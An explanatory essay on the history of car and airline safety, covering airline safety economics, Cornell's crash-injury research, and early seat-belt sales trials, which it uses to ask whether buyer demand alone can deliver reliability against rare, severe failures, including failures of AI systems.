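# Car and aircraft safety history as a test of whether market demand delivers reliability

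## How market demand could make products safer, and when it would not

Driving and flying have both become much safer over the past century. *Methodological Shortcomings and Opportunities in Automobile Safety Research* (Maheshri and Winston 2026) estimates that Americans' rate of death in car crashes fell by about 3 percent a year on average between 1920 and 2010. The risk fell faster on large American airlines, by more than 90 percent in thirty-five years according to *The Economics of Commercial Transportation Safety* (Savage 1999). During those decades car makers and airlines competed for customers who said they cared about safety, but outside researchers also studied crash injuries, public officials investigated wrecks, and legislatures passed safety laws. Each of these could explain part of the improvement, and scholars still disagree about how much. People who expect customers to pay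 AI developers for work on rare and severe failures are assuming something like the view that customer demand would have made cars and planes safer even without the research, investigations, and laws.

Market demand means what buyers will pay for, including their readiness to leave a seller whose product has failed. A passenger who books with a rival airline after a crash is part of market demand, as is one who pays extra for safety beforehand. Reliability is how consistently a product does what it should, without harmful failure. An owner can usually judge it, for example by whether a car starts on cold mornings. Tail reliability is reliability in the rare conditions where failures are most severe. It is harder for an owner to judge, since they may never learn whether the car's door latches would have held in a collision. Crashworthiness is how well a vehicle protects its occupants once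 a crash happens. It does not include preventing the crash, which depends on brakes, tires and drivers.

### How buyers can reward a safer seller

The case for relying on buyers starts from the seller's self-interest. Writers at FEE, an American free-market foundation, argue that crashes cost money, so a firm that wants profits has to cater to its customers' wish to stay alive. This reasoning is sound when buyers can see how safe a product is before it fails, or when the seller bears the whole loss afterward. Fully informed passengers would pay for the protection they wanted, and an airline that had to pay in full for every death would buy the right amount of safety even if its passengers knew nothing. In practice both conditions hold in part, and the ways a market can reward safety depend on them differently.

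The most direct reward for making a product safer is a higher price. Economists call the most a buyer would pay for a feature the buyer's willingness to pay, and they estimate it from prices, choices or surveys. Savage's *Competition on the Basis of Safety?* describes two airlines that fly the same route, one safer and more expensive than the other. Each passenger weighs the difference in fare against the difference in crash risk, multiplied by how strongly that passenger wants to avoid a crash. Those who care most choose the safer airline, the rest choose the cheaper one, and both airlines make money because offering different levels of safety lets them avoid a price war. The theory therefore predicts that airlines should want to differ in safety, but they mostly don't. Statisticians who compare mainstream airlines within a region usually cannot tell their safety records apart, and airlines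 rarely mention safety in their advertising.

Savage's main explanation is that passengers could not recognise a safer airline if one existed. They can compare legroom and fares, but even professionals find it hard to estimate the chance of a crash. Repeat business gives restaurants a reason to maintain quality, but it does little for airline safety because nearly every trip on a careless airline ends safely. Freight customers are better able to judge carriers. Large shippers deal with a few carriers under close contracts, and even small shippers send goods daily and regularly settle claims for minor damage, so they learn how carefully a carrier works without waiting for a disaster. Repeat business does discipline sellers when customers can observe small failures that go along with large ones.

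Reputation helps passengers avoid the worst airlines. Savage thinks passengers can probably identify a notoriously bad airline from press coverage, word of mouth or a fare too low to cover proper maintenance. They have much less information for ranking the respectable ones, because crashes are rare and often have such unusual causes that passengers cannot tell whether to blame the airline, the weather or bad luck. An accident investigation, an official inquiry into the causes of a crash that is kept separate from blame and punishment, can resolve some of this uncertainty. Airlines also have reason not to advertise that they crash less often than their rivals, because doing so reminds passengers that airliners crash.

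Insurance and liability can give sellers a financial reason to make products safer even when buyers can't judge safety themselves. An insurer turns a crash that might happen in fifteen years into a premium due this year, which helps with firms that neglect the future, provided the insurer can detect neglect. Otherwise, a carrier can cut maintenance and leave the insurer to bear the added risk. Liability doesn't require customers to judge safety beforehand, and it also protects people on the ground, whose safety ticket buyers may not consider. But it pays out only what courts award and the firm can afford. When Savage wrote in 1999, an international treaty, the Warsaw Convention, limited awards to passengers on international flights, and a carrier near bankruptcy can disregard a large judgment because others would bear the loss. Money is also poor compensation for death. In economic theory,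 liability fully substitutes for informed customers only if they are indifferent to risk itself, share the same tastes, and receive compensation for everything they lose, including grief and pain.

Courts and compulsory insurance are legal institutions, so a seller who adds a safety feature for fear of a lawsuit is responding to law as well as to customers. The word "voluntary" is therefore ambiguous in this history.

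### What an airline chooses when it bears part of the loss

Savage's model puts these pressures into a single sum. For each flight,

expected safety cost = prevention cost + (crash probability × the loss the airline itself bears).

Prevention covers better pilots, training, rest, maintenance and equipment, and each further cut in risk costs more than the one before. The airline's own loss from a crash includes the wrecked aircraft, injured staff, legal compensation, higher insurance premiums, any business lost from passengers who avoid the airline afterwards and any rise in its cost of capital. As safety rises, the sum of prevention costs and expected crash losses follows a U-shape. It is high when the airline spends little and crashes often, and high again when the airline spends heavily to make crashes very rare. The sum is lowest where one more dollar of prevention saves one dollar of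 the airline's expected loss. No sensible airline would go below that level of safety, since it could become safer and save money. Going above it costs the airline money, so it will do so only if somebody pays for the extra safety.

Some invented numbers make the shortfall concrete. Suppose prevention costs k/p dollars per flight, where p is the probability of a crash on that flight and k is 0.0001, so that halving the risk doubles the bill. A crash destroys $1.6 billion of value: 150 passengers at $10 million each, plus $100 million for the aircraft. Suppose also that the airline bears only the $100 million. It then picks p to make k/p + p × $100 million as small as possible, and calculus gives the answer as the square root of k divided by the loss. The same rule covers any other loss the airline might have to bear:

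| Loss the airline counts | Crash probability it chooses | Prevention per flight |
|---|---|---|
| $100 million (aircraft only) | 1 in 1 million | $100 |
| $400 million (aircraft plus $2 million per passenger) | 1 in 2 million | $200 |
| $1.6 billion (the whole loss) | 1 in 4 million | $400 |

An airline that stands to lose only its aircraft spends $100 a flight on safety. If it counted everyone's losses, it would spend $400 and crash a quarter as often. The middle row shows the effect of partial liability. If courts awarded a fifth of each passenger's loss, the airline would crash half as often as it would with no liability. The crash rate is inversely proportional to the square root of the loss the airline bears, so that loss has to quadruple to halve the rate again.

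Some crashes would still happen at the safety level in the bottom row. Reducing the risk further, to 1 in 8 million, would cost another $400 per flight and save only $200 in expected losses. Economists take it for granted that some risk is not worth removing. A Cato Institute essay on air safety rules, for example, puts the right amount of safety at the point where the last dollar spent buys a dollar of benefit. The airline in the top row stops spending long before that point.

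Informed passengers would pay enough to close the gap themselves. The extra $300 per flight comes to $2 per passenger and lowers each passenger's risk of dying by 0.75 in a million, which is worth $7.50 at $10 million a life. Because the airline would also lose fewer aircraft, its net cost would rise by $225 per flight, or $1.50 a seat, so any fare increase between $1.50 and $7.50 would leave both sides better off. Informed passengers who valued their own lives at more than about $2.7 million would accept a $2 surcharge.

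Uninformed passengers see two tickets, one of them $2 more expensive. Suppose each airline flies 100,000 times a year. After five years the careful airline has an 88 percent chance of a clean record and the careless one a 61 percent chance, so more likely than not neither has crashed and their records look identical. The careful airline then cannot prove that it is safer. A careless airline can also charge the extra $2, spend none of it on safety, and go years without being found out. Savage calls this cheating and thinks firms close to bankruptcy are the most likely to try it. His example is railroads in the American East and Midwest, some of which let their infrastructure decay in the 1960s as their finances failed. Shippers were slow to notice, and the long improvement in collisions, derailments and staff casualties reversed.

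Psychologists have found that people overestimate dramatic, infrequent causes of death, and in a 1978 survey of thirty risks, commercial aviation provoked the most dread. Savage accepts that dread should raise the general level of safety the public demands from airlines, and suspects that it helps explain why flying is so safe. But dread gives no single airline a reason to outspend its rivals on safety unless passengers can tell which airlines are safer. Exaggerated fear can even reduce demand for safety, because passengers who think crashes are common whatever an airline does will not pay for the precautions that prevent them.

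In the example, a crash costs the airline only the price of the aircraft, but real airlines also pay compensation and lose bookings. Economists measure the stock-market part of that penalty with event studies, which track how far a share price departs from its expected path after an event. Stamolampros, reviewing earlier research, describes the airline's own cost as significantly smaller than the cost to society. The example also assumes that managers can set an exact crash probability, such as 1 in 4 million. They can decide on training and maintenance, but they can't control the probability that precisely, because accidents in complicated systems usually need several defences to fail together. An airline may therefore fall short of its own target without knowing it.

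### Why Carlin thought the car market had failed

An airline loses its aircraft in a crash. A car maker has already been paid when its customer crashes, so apart from lawsuits and lost future sales it loses close to nothing. Carlin (1968), in *Vehicle safety*, an early study of this problem published by the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, argued that the free market had not promoted safer designs for two main reasons: manufacturers did not believe they would profit from them, and the public had not shown enough interest to prove the manufacturers wrong. To the extent that this lack of interest was unjustified, Carlin blamed poor information about how vehicles performed and buyers' faulty judgment of what safety was worth to them. He concluded that anyone who wanted to rely on the market should fix those two problems.

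Manufacturers talked as though Carlin had described them correctly. Asked why the industry did not design more safety into its cars, Ford's Lee Iacocca replied that "styling sells cars and safety does not", according to Time's *Why Cars Must-and Can-Be Made Safer*. The industry's favourite evidence was a heavily promoted 1956 Ford that had sold badly. But the two parts of Carlin's explanation reinforce each other. Buyers cannot show much interest in protection that nobody offers or describes to them, and sellers who see no interest keep offering none. Low sales of safety features in such a market might mean that people did not want them, or that they had never had a fair chance to consider them.

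That ambiguity remained after informing buyers became a public project. A National Academies committee later concluded that "which car is safest", perhaps the most common question buyers asked, had no good answer, since vehicles, drivers and roads combine in ways that are hard to predict. The committee proposed an overall crashworthiness rating for new cars, and the industry opposed it. Sellers of middling products have an incentive to keep safety hard to see, and *Using Safety Labels to Make Cars Safer*, in Issues in Science and Technology, calls the opposition unsurprising because a simple summary score would have hurt some models and some firms.

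According to a Mercatus Center paper, early supporters of federal standards also blamed weak competition, arguing that three dominant manufacturers had less reason than competing firms to give buyers what they wanted. If so, the surge in imports in later decades should have eased the problem. The paper raises the question of why the rules stayed as competition grew.

Ignorance cannot fully explain weak demand for safety. In *Auto Safety Regulation* (1981), Arnould and Grabowski pointed out that fewer than 20 percent of car occupants wore seat belts, although the belts were already in the cars, took only a moment to fasten, and many studies had found them highly effective. They examined imperfect information and costs that fall on other people as possible reasons. Savage (2021), in *Economics of Transportation Safety*, adds misjudgment: most drivers think they are better than average, and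 each safe trip confirms their view that crashes happen to other people. He rates misjudgment by individuals a substantial failure in private driving and poor information a lesser one. For passenger carriers, he rates poor information a substantial failure, along with carriers' neglect of future losses, and misjudgment by individuals a lesser one. Crash ratings, if anyone could produce good ones for airlines, should therefore help airline passengers more than drivers who know about seat belts but don't wear them.

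### Why the counterfactual is the hard part

Safety improved while firms competed for customers, but that alone tells us little about whether customer demand caused the improvement. To credit market demand, we have to show that buyers could perceive a difference in safety and had a chance to pay for it, that sellers changed their products in response, and that the change would have reached the same range of buyers at about the same time had nobody compelled it. Delay counts as failure here, because if a feature arrives ten years late, people die in those years whom it would have saved. The claim that law was responsible needs equally strong evidence. Both claims depend on what would have happened without the law, research or event under study, which nobody can observe.

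A mandate is a legal requirement that every product sold have a feature or meet a performance standard. The most important mandate for American cars is Standard 208, the federal standard on protecting occupants, which made seat belts and later airbags compulsory. Airbags and automatic belts are passive restraints, which protect occupants without any action on their part. In *50 Years of Vehicle Safety Standards Saved Hundreds of Thousands of Lives*, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety agency, credits its standards with preventing more than 860,000 deaths from 1968 through 2019.

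*From Command and Control to Collaboration and Deference*, by the legal scholars Mashaw and Harfst, had already questioned an earlier version of NHTSA's calculations in 2017. The agency had linked eighteen life-saving technologies in passenger cars to its standards. Manufacturers had introduced all eighteen before the relevant standard took effect, and fourteen were in at least half of new cars by then. Yet of the 328,551 lives that the agency thought vehicle technologies had saved between 1960 and 2002, it attributed fewer than 14 percent to voluntary improvements by industry. Much of the gap comes from how the agency classified installations. Electronic stability control, which brakes individual wheels to stop a skid, appeared in cars in 1998. As a mandate phased in from 2009 to 2012, the agency began counting new installations as mandated instead of voluntary, although many manufacturers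 would presumably have gone on fitting the system.

Nine of the fourteen widespread technologies, however, were covered by NHTSA's first batch of rules, which Congress had told the agency to base on existing safety standards, so their overlap with industry practice was deliberate. NHTSA has since tried to separate the effects of its rules from those of voluntary adoption more carefully. Simons, Blincoe and Kahane (2024), in *Historical Analysis of Costs and Benefits of FMVSS*, attribute 63 percent of the net benefits from 1968 to 2019 to the agency's requirements and the other 37 percent to standards that manufacturers met voluntarily. The earlier estimate, which counted lives, put the voluntary share under 14 percent. The two estimates use different measures and cover different periods, but the gap suggests that the result depends heavily on how improvements are classified as required or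 voluntary.

Mashaw and Harfst draw a second argument from NHTSA's figures. Between 1966 and 2012 the death rate for people in cars and light trucks fell from 4.57 to 0.82 per 100 million miles. NHTSA estimated that it would have fallen to 1.96 without any of the new safety technologies, because of safer roads, better trauma care, less drunk driving and changes in who drives and where. On that estimate, these other factors account for about 70 percent of the improvement. This weakens the case for market demand as much as the case for mandates, because the technologies left out include those that manufacturers fitted by choice. The percentage also depends on the order of subtraction. Measured against the 1.96 expected without them, the technologies cut the death rate by 58 percent.

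Voluntary adoption before a mandate is only limited evidence that market demand makes cars safer. In 2005 buyers could get a built-in rear-view camera on only 5 percent of cars. By 2014, when NHTSA required them, cameras were standard or optional on 85 percent. Buyers liked them for parking, and the added safety was a by-product. But in 2007 Congress had ordered NHTSA to write a rule, so for most of that period manufacturers knew a requirement was coming. They also faced design lawsuits, in which juries compare a car with what competitors sell. Adoption can also stall, as it did in the early 2000s, when anti-lock brakes had been stuck for several years at about 63 percent of new cars, with no sign that buyers wanted more. Adoption is a poor guide to how many lives a feature saves. NHTSA had found no reliable evidence that anti-lock brakes reduced deaths in light vehicles, so the stall may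 have done little harm.

Maheshri and Winston see a deeper problem in the studies of individual safety features. A driver's chance of dying is the chance of crashing multiplied by the chance of dying in the crash, but police accident reports cover only people who crashed. Cautious drivers are more likely both to wear belts and to avoid crashing, while a driver who feels protected by an airbag may go faster. Comparing belted and unbelted people in crashes therefore cannot show how many deaths belts prevent. Crash tests avoid the problem of who chooses to buckle up, but they leave out driver behaviour entirely. To estimate causal effects, Maheshri and Winston put more trust in totals for whole areas, such as states, when an outside change affects some places but not other similar ones, though they concede that such changes are not always available. Their criticism of the rest of the field is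 probably too severe for crashworthiness in the strict sense, since slamming a dummy into a barrier does measure how well the car protects a body in that collision, though not what a law or a sales campaign achieved.

The long-term trend in road deaths is weak evidence for either side. If deaths per mile were falling for more than forty years before Congress passed a car safety law, a sceptic can say that the later decline continued an existing trend. A supporter can answer that such declines stop without new effort, and point to the years since 2010, when the American rate stopped falling. Sales trials, comparisons between places with and without a law, share prices and company archives each give only partial evidence of what would have happened without safety laws.

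### Dates to keep in mind

Most of the dates for railroads, ships and trucks come from Savage's 1999 survey, and most of those for cars come from Mashaw and Harfst. Savage dates federal safety regulation of commercial aviation from 1958, but the first federal aviation standards were in place in 1926.

| Year | Event |
|---|---|
| 1893 | Federal safety regulation of American railroads begins |
| 1914 | Governments agree international safety rules for ships, two years after the *Titanic* sank |
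| 1926 | First federal standards for American aviation |
| 1940 | Federal safety regulation of trucking begins |
| 1956 | Ford promotes its "safety car" |
| 1958 | Congress overhauls federal regulation of aviation |
| 1966 | Congress passes the National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act, the basis for federal car standards |
| 1968 | The first federal car standards take effect; RAND publishes Carlin's paper |
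| 1974 | NHTSA's early burst of rule-writing ends, and the agency turns towards recalls |
| 1991 | Congress begins ordering NHTSA to write particular safety rules |

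## Archival history: who paid for crash-injury research

Before anyone could sell a crashworthy car, someone had to find out how crashes injure people. Surviving reports, resolutions and sponsor lists show that funders outside the car industry paid for most of this research until the mid-1950s.

At first nobody paid for crash-injury research. Hugh DeHaven, an American inventor, survived a mid-air collision in 1917 while training as a military pilot. In hospital he became convinced that better engineering would have prevented his worst injuries, according to the abstract of *Safety in accidents* in *Technology and Culture*. He then studied the subject privately for some fifteen years, according to *Head Knocker/Hugh DeHaven and Collision Safety* by the consumer advocate Ralph Nader. In the 1930s DeHaven pestered the small aviation world with his ideas. Safety officials at the Department of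 Commerce came to take him seriously but gave him no research money.

DeHaven collected cases of people who had lived through falls that should have killed them. One man fell from a 175-foot smokestack onto loose rubble and went back to work after a day in hospital. DeHaven's explanation was that the body can absorb a great deal of force if it has enough time and distance in which to stop. If the body slows at a constant rate,

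deceleration (in multiples of gravity) = speed² ÷ (2 × gravity × stopping distance).

In 1942 DeHaven published his study of falls in the journal *War Medicine*. He concluded that a body can briefly withstand 200 times gravity if the force acts across its length, and that designers of aircraft and cars could use this to save lives. He also said that hitting a surface at 50 miles per hour is easier on the head than slipping on ice if the surface gives way by five or six inches. A head that hits ice at 15 miles per hour and stops within a quarter of an inch decelerates at about 360 times gravity, while one that hits a metal panel at 50 miles per hour and dents it by six inches decelerates at about 170.

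Government funding began during the war. In 1942 DeHaven founded the Crash Injury Research project at Cornell University's medical college, with initial support from the National Research Council, a scientific body that advises the US government. The Civil Aeronautics Board, which then oversaw airline safety, supplied accident records. Funding shrank when the war ended, according to the Flight Safety Foundation's *Hugh DeHaven*, and in 1945 DeHaven and three colleagues set up that foundation as another organisation to carry on the work. Its first money came from a philanthropic trust, the Friendship Fund. One founder wanted the foundation to be free of pressure from manufacturers and airlines.

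The Air Force paid for the most famous experiments. John Stapp, an Air Force doctor, strapped himself into rocket-propelled sleds to learn how much deceleration a restrained person could survive. Hymel's *This Month in Air Force Medical Service History* counts 29 rides, the last in December 1954, with speeds of up to 632 miles per hour and forces of 40 times gravity. The fastest ride stopped in 1.4 seconds, according to the Stapp Association. Stapp became interested in cars because the Air Force lost some 700 men in plane crashes and 628 in car accidents in one year, according to Time's *The Fastest Man on Earth*. He began sending dummies in salvaged cars into walls of wood and concrete.

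### From preventing crashes to packaging people

Road safety campaigns had concentrated on preventing crashes through better drivers, stricter policing and safer roads. DeHaven assumed that some crashes would happen anyway and asked what the vehicle did to the people inside. The Rumpus' *What's Good for General Motors Was…* (2009) quotes his comparison of the usual standard of protection to "shipping fragile, valuable objects loose inside a container". The comparison gave his approach its name, the packaging principle. A shipper wants a box that doesn't collapse, a lid that stays shut, contents that can't move and soft material around them. Cornell engineers later built an exhibition car along these lines, with a stronger body, doors that would hold in a crash, restraints for the occupants and an interior without sharp knobs. Nader described it in a 1959 magazine article, which the Center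 for Auto Safety (2016) has republished. Its designers intended occupants to come through a head-on collision at 50 miles per hour with scratches at most.

The evidence on cars began in 1949, when Sergeant Elmer Paul of the Indiana State Police started asking officers to record in detail how people had died in crashes that looked survivable. The records showed that people died because the crash threw them out of the car or against its interior, a pattern nobody had documented before. *Seat Belts* (Ronan, 1979), a history that NHTSA commissioned, names no outside sponsor for Paul's work.

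In 1951 the insurer Liberty Mutual and Hickok, a leading maker of seat belts, asked Cornell to study how car crashes injure people. The Cornell Aeronautical Laboratory crashed cars and analysed the film in slow motion. The Henry Ford's museum record *Automobile Crash Safety Research* (1953) lists Liberty Mutual as the sponsor of one of the laboratory's reports. Cornell's medical college collected data on real accidents through the Automotive Crash Injury Research project, which DeHaven directed. The project's main sponsor was the military, with money from the Army's Surgeon General.

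Some of this money came from the market, through two private firms, Liberty Mutual and Hickok. Liberty Mutual paid claims when policyholders got hurt, and Hickok hoped to sell belts. The Army and Air Force lost trained men in crashes. All four had a financial or practical stake in reducing injuries. Car makers did not share that stake because they were paid before any crash happened.

### What the wrecks showed about ejection

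The Cornell project set out to collect injury records good enough to test beliefs such as the common one that being "thrown clear" of a crash was safer than staying in the car. From 1953 it worked in selected counties of Indiana, Maryland and North Carolina, where for sixty days highway patrolmen and doctors filled in long forms on the damage to every wrecked car and the injuries to everyone in it. Ronan calls this the first statistically valid collection of data on accident injuries.

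The results appeared in December 1954. Ejection accounted for the injuries of about 20 percent of victims, and it more than doubled the risk of significant injury. People were ejected mainly through the doors. *Evaluation of Effectiveness of Door Locks on Pre-1956 and Post-1955 Automobiles*, a later Cornell paper by Garrett, reports that one or both front doors had come open in about 44 percent of cars in crashes that hurt someone. The researchers suggested better door latches and seat belts.

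The comparison had a weakness, because violent crashes throw out more people and also kill more of those who stay inside. Tourin's *Ejection and Automobile Fatalities* (1958) addressed this with a larger Cornell sample of 3,261 cars and 7,337 occupants. Overall, 12.1 percent of ejected people died, against 2.5 percent of those who stayed in. Tourin then compared people in the same seats in crashes of similar severity. In moderately severe crashes, for example, 14 of 115 ejected front-right passengers died, compared with 6 of the 578 who stayed inside. At the lower rate, about one of the 115 would have died. Across all seats and severities, 121 ejected people died, where Tourin would have expected 53 deaths if they had stayed inside.

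Crash severity therefore explained a good part of the five-to-one gap, but ejection still more than doubled deaths among the people ejected. Tourin calculated that keeping everyone inside would have prevented a quarter of the deaths in the sample. The data left out crashes that hurt nobody, which inflates both death rates. The effect is probably larger for people who stayed inside, since few people are thrown from a moving car unhurt.

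### Doctors appeal to the manufacturers, then to government

Doctors, who treated the victims, were the first large group to act on the findings. In October 1953 the Colorado State Medical Society urged manufacturers to fit every car with belts that met the 3,000-pound strength requirement for aircraft. In June 1954 the American Medical Association's delegates asked manufacturers to consider fitting belts and to give more weight to safety in design. In February 1955 the regents of the American College of Surgeons approved a longer list: doors that would stay shut, seats that would stay in place, interiors that absorbed energy, and belts that could hold a person at 20 times gravity. At 20 times gravity, a 160-pound person pulls on the belt with 3,200 pounds of force.

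These were requests for voluntary action. In November 1955, two years after the Colorado appeal, Clarence Owen, a Michigan delegate to the American Medical Association, introduced a resolution calling for federal regulation. Owen wanted the president to ask Congress for a national body to approve and regulate car safety standards. The shift toward calls for regulation began before Congress passed any car safety law and before anyone knew how Ford's 1956 safety campaign would turn out.

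Some doctors claimed more than the evidence supported. In a surgical journal in December 1954, Horace Campbell claimed that belts and similar measures could have prevented 70 to 80 percent of deaths and injuries. John Moore, who succeeded DeHaven as director of the Cornell project, declined to predict how many deaths belts would prevent and called them a basic device to use until something better was available.

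### What the car makers did

Ford began its own crash-injury research in 1951, the year Liberty Mutual approached Cornell. Its executive safety engineer, Alex Haynes, had spent eight years in the aircraft industry and wanted to measure the forces on a body in a crash and design the interior to reduce them. In February 1954 he took his first results to Ford's product planning committee, which let him expand the work. In 1955 Ford compared 81 cars with belts and 81 without, matched by weight, speed, type of accident and other conditions, and found about 60 percent less injury with belts. The sample was small, and Garrett reports that a larger study by Cornell and California in 1960 found a reduction of about 35 percent in major and fatal injuries. In September 1955 Ford also crashed two cars carrying early dummies in front of an invited audience near Detroit, to demonstrate its engineers' effort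 to "package the passenger" (Ford 2021).

Ford then offered Cornell a large donation to check and extend the ejection findings. Moore refused it because money from a single company might make the results look biased. Haynes arranged for him to approach Chrysler and General Motors. Chrysler agreed at once to match Ford's grant. General Motors' engineering vice-president, Charles Chayne, said the company had no interest, and its president and honorary chairman both upheld the refusal. From 1955 through 1957 Ford and Chrysler together gave $600,000, half of the project's budget. General Motors contributed only indirectly, through the manufacturers' trade association, which took over the funding in 1958. *Preliminary Report Automobile Side Window Glass*, a Cornell study from that year, lists the Army, the National Institutes of Health, Ford and Chrysler as sponsors.

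Nader's column on DeHaven credits Cornell's achievements to a tiny government budget and leaves out these grants. In his 1959 article, he claims that in one case manufacturers gave money when the findings became embarrassing. He also describes researchers who kept their disgust private because they needed to stay on good terms with the industry. Ronan's account is kinder to Ford, which had begun its own research four years before it offered the money. The dates don't rule out either reading, since Ford wanted the data and the published results were already uncomfortable for every car maker.

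General Motors' refusal reflected its view that safety meant preventing accidents, which was the job of driving schools, police forces and highway engineers. It did not think manufacturers should take up reducing injuries once a crash had begun, and talk of crashes might frighten customers. The emphasis on prevention had some merit, since safer roads and less drunk driving contributed heavily to the later fall in road deaths. But it left nobody responsible for making parts such as door latches safer in a crash.

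The same division shaped the industry's review of seat belts in 1955. Howard Gandelot, General Motors' safety engineer, chaired a trade association committee that judged belts "not essential for safe driving". That was true, but it had little to do with surviving a crash. The committee also worried that belts could cause injuries. Gandelot said its members were impressed by research at Ohio State University, where experimenters dropped dogs in a cage with window-washers' belts strapped across their stomachs and found internal damage. Ford and Chrysler rejected the committee's conclusions, and the association never released the report.

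Caution about seat belts was more defensible in 1955 than it looks now. The strongest evidence for them came from aircraft, including a 1953 Cornell study of 1,039 survivors of light-plane crashes, and Moore would not estimate the benefit in cars. But General Motors had just turned down a chance to pay for better evidence. Ronan draws much of this account from magazine interviews and from Moore, whom the company had rebuffed, so General Motors' reasoning may have been more mixed than it appears from the quotations.

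### Whether the industry would have got there alone

The records show that Cornell's findings reached the top of General Motors, since Moore took his appeal to its president. We can't tell from them what car makers would have discovered without Cornell's work. Ford is the strongest example in the industry's favor, because it started its research voluntarily and chose to fund outsiders. But Haynes brought his approach from aviation, where public money had paid for much of the research, and he followed the Cornell findings closely.

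Door locks are the clearest example of manufacturers acting on outside research without a law. In 1956, little more than a year after the first ejection report, American car makers introduced stronger locks on nearly all their new cars. Garrett compared 8,606 older cars with 5,529 newer ones and found that doors opened 33 percent less often, ejections fell by 40 percent and dangerous or fatal injuries fell by 12 percent. Injuries among people who stayed inside hardly changed, which supports the view that the locks made the difference. But Bross, in *How To Cut the Highway Toll in Half* (1960), found only about a 25 percent improvement in rollovers, where ejected people had roughly 17 times the death rate of those who stayed in. He thought another quarter-inch of steel in a bolt-type lock could probably hold the door. He doubted that manufacturers could go much further, because small differences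 in price or styling might decide sales, and he thought a maker that put safety first would need legislation and public support to protect it from competitors.

Garrett estimated that 1,800 fewer people would die each year if every car had the new locks. By that figure, if the manufacturers had designed the same lock five years later without Cornell and fitted it just as quickly, roughly 9,000 more people would have died, spread over the years that the locks took to reach every car on the road.

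## Sales trials: seat belts in 1949 and 1956, airbags in the 1970s

Cornell's researchers showed that people who stayed inside a crashing car were more likely to live. The American carmakers Nash (in 1949), Ford (in 1956) and General Motors (between 1974 and 1976) tested whether buyers would pay for equipment that kept people inside. Car executives later cited disappointing sales as proof that "safety doesn't sell".

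A well-designed trial would offer similar buyers the same car with and without the safety feature, at several prices, through dealers who understood it. None of the three companies did this. Each sold its cars while styling, fuel, rivals and government policy were changing, so sales figures mean little unless we know what buyers heard about the feature and whether they could get it.

### Nash's belts, 1949

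Nash installed seat belts in 40,000 cars. Ronan reports that when the company checked a year later, people had used the belts in only 1,000 of the cars. George Romney of American Motors, which by then included Nash, told Congress that the public did not want belts and that customers had asked dealers to take them out.

The Nash figure measures how many people wore belts that were already in their cars, though it became standard evidence that buyers reject safety. It is poor evidence of willingness to pay, because Nash chose to install the belts rather than buyers ordering them. Ronan gives no price for the belts and mentions no campaign to explain them. He says nobody made a serious, well-financed effort to teach motorists about belts until 1955. *The Greatest Show of Love* (University of Illinois Archives, 2022) reports that many people also still believed it was safer to be "thrown clear"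 in a crash. Cornell's first figures on ejection came five years after Nash introduced its belts.

Better information would probably have raised the 2.5 percent, but by less than safety campaigners hoped, since most people still weren't wearing seat belts when Arnould and Grabowski wrote three decades later.

### The belts that buyers could get

By the mid-1950s drivers could buy seat belts from accessory makers. About eight firms made car belts in the year before Ford's safety campaign, and 125 did once car makers began offering them as options in 1956. A single belt cost about $10 and took two or three hours to fit, and a home mechanic who drilled through the floor could hit a fuel line. In the 1956 Chevrolet and Buick, the belt ran across sharp metal edges at the base of the seat that could cut through the webbing.

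Shoppers also could not tell a strong belt from a weak one by looking at it. Early in 1956 Consumers Union, a non-profit product-testing group, bought 39 brands and put them through tests devised by the Cornell Aeronautical Laboratory. Buckles broke, stitching tore and floor brackets ruptured. Consumers Union judged 26 brands unacceptable, including belts that Chevrolet, Pontiac, Studebaker and Packard sold as options on their own cars. Every brand also stained the test fabric to some degree, which gave some support to the common complaint that belts ruined clothes.

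Insurers had tried to prevent this problem. In November 1954, at the request of an insurance trade association, the American Standards Association brought together belt makers, car makers, insurers and safety groups to write a common specification. Most participants wanted one. The Society of Automotive Engineers and the Automobile Manufacturers Association, in which General Motors was the dominant member, opposed the project. The manufacturers' association called it premature and said it would duplicate the engineers' work, but conceded that the engineers would not finish until the late 1950s. A ballot then produced no consensus, and the American Standards Association dropped the project.

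The engineers published recommendations in November 1955, so blocking the standard caused a shorter delay than the manufacturers' forecast implied. But nobody had to follow the recommendations, and most of the belts that Consumers Union bought a few months later were still inadequate, though some had probably been made before the recommendations came out. People in 1956 therefore had good reason to hesitate before buying a belt, and in the sales figures their hesitation would have looked like indifference to safety.

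### Ford's safety campaign, 1956

Ford ran the most serious of the three trials. Its 1956 cars came standard with stronger door latches, a recessed steering wheel that collapsed slowly on impact and a less dangerous rear-view mirror. Seat belts and crash padding for the dashboard and sun visors were optional, and Ford supplied them at cost. Padding alone was $16, and padding with belts was $25. The $9 difference matches the belt price in The Henry Ford's *New Ford Seat Belts, an Important Feature of Ford Lifeguard Design*. But dealers charged $12 to fit a pair, and Ronan puts the full cost of a front pair at about $30, so some customers paid much more than $9.

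Ford had considered putting belts in every car instead. Five belts at about $5 each would have added $25 to the cost of a car, or more than $37.5 million over the 1.5 million cars it hoped to sell. Ford judged this too risky for a device the public had not learned to use.

Ford raised its advertising budget by 30 percent to $21.8 million and set aside a third of it, about $7.3 million, to promote safety. It placed an advertisement in *Parents' Magazine* headlined "You'll be safer in a '56 Ford!" (The Henry Ford, *1956 Ford Ad, "You'll Be Safer in a '56 Ford!"*). On live television, a crane lifted a car by its seat belt. Dealers got brochures with photographs of crashed Fords beside crashed Chevrolets. John Moore, the Cornell project's director, introduced the new models on a television special that Ford sponsored.

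A month after the launch, nearly 60 percent of car owners in a national survey understood what the safety package was for and associated it with Ford. Ignorance of the package was therefore a less convincing explanation for poor sales than it had been for Nash.

Ford compared the demand for its two safety options with the first-year demand for others:

| Option | First year | Share of Ford buyers who ordered it |
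|---|---|---|
| Crash padding | 1956 | 45% |
| Automatic transmission | 1951 | 25% |
| Seat belts | 1956 | 11.2%, or "one of every seven" |
| Tinted glass | 1952 | 6% |
| Power steering | 1953 | 4% |

Ford boasted that no option in its history had caught on as fast as the safety features. The comparison favors them, because Ford sold them at cost and an automatic transmission was far more expensive. Still, almost half of all buyers paid extra for a padded dashboard, which is hard to reconcile with the view that nobody would pay for protection.

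The same customers saw padding and belts in the same showrooms during the same campaign. Four times as many chose padding, although belts cost only about $5 more, even with the $12 fitting charge. Unlike padding, a belt works only if its owner fastens it on every trip, and many people found belts uncomfortable or feared being trapped by one in a burning or sinking car. Some buyers may also have liked the look of a padded dashboard.

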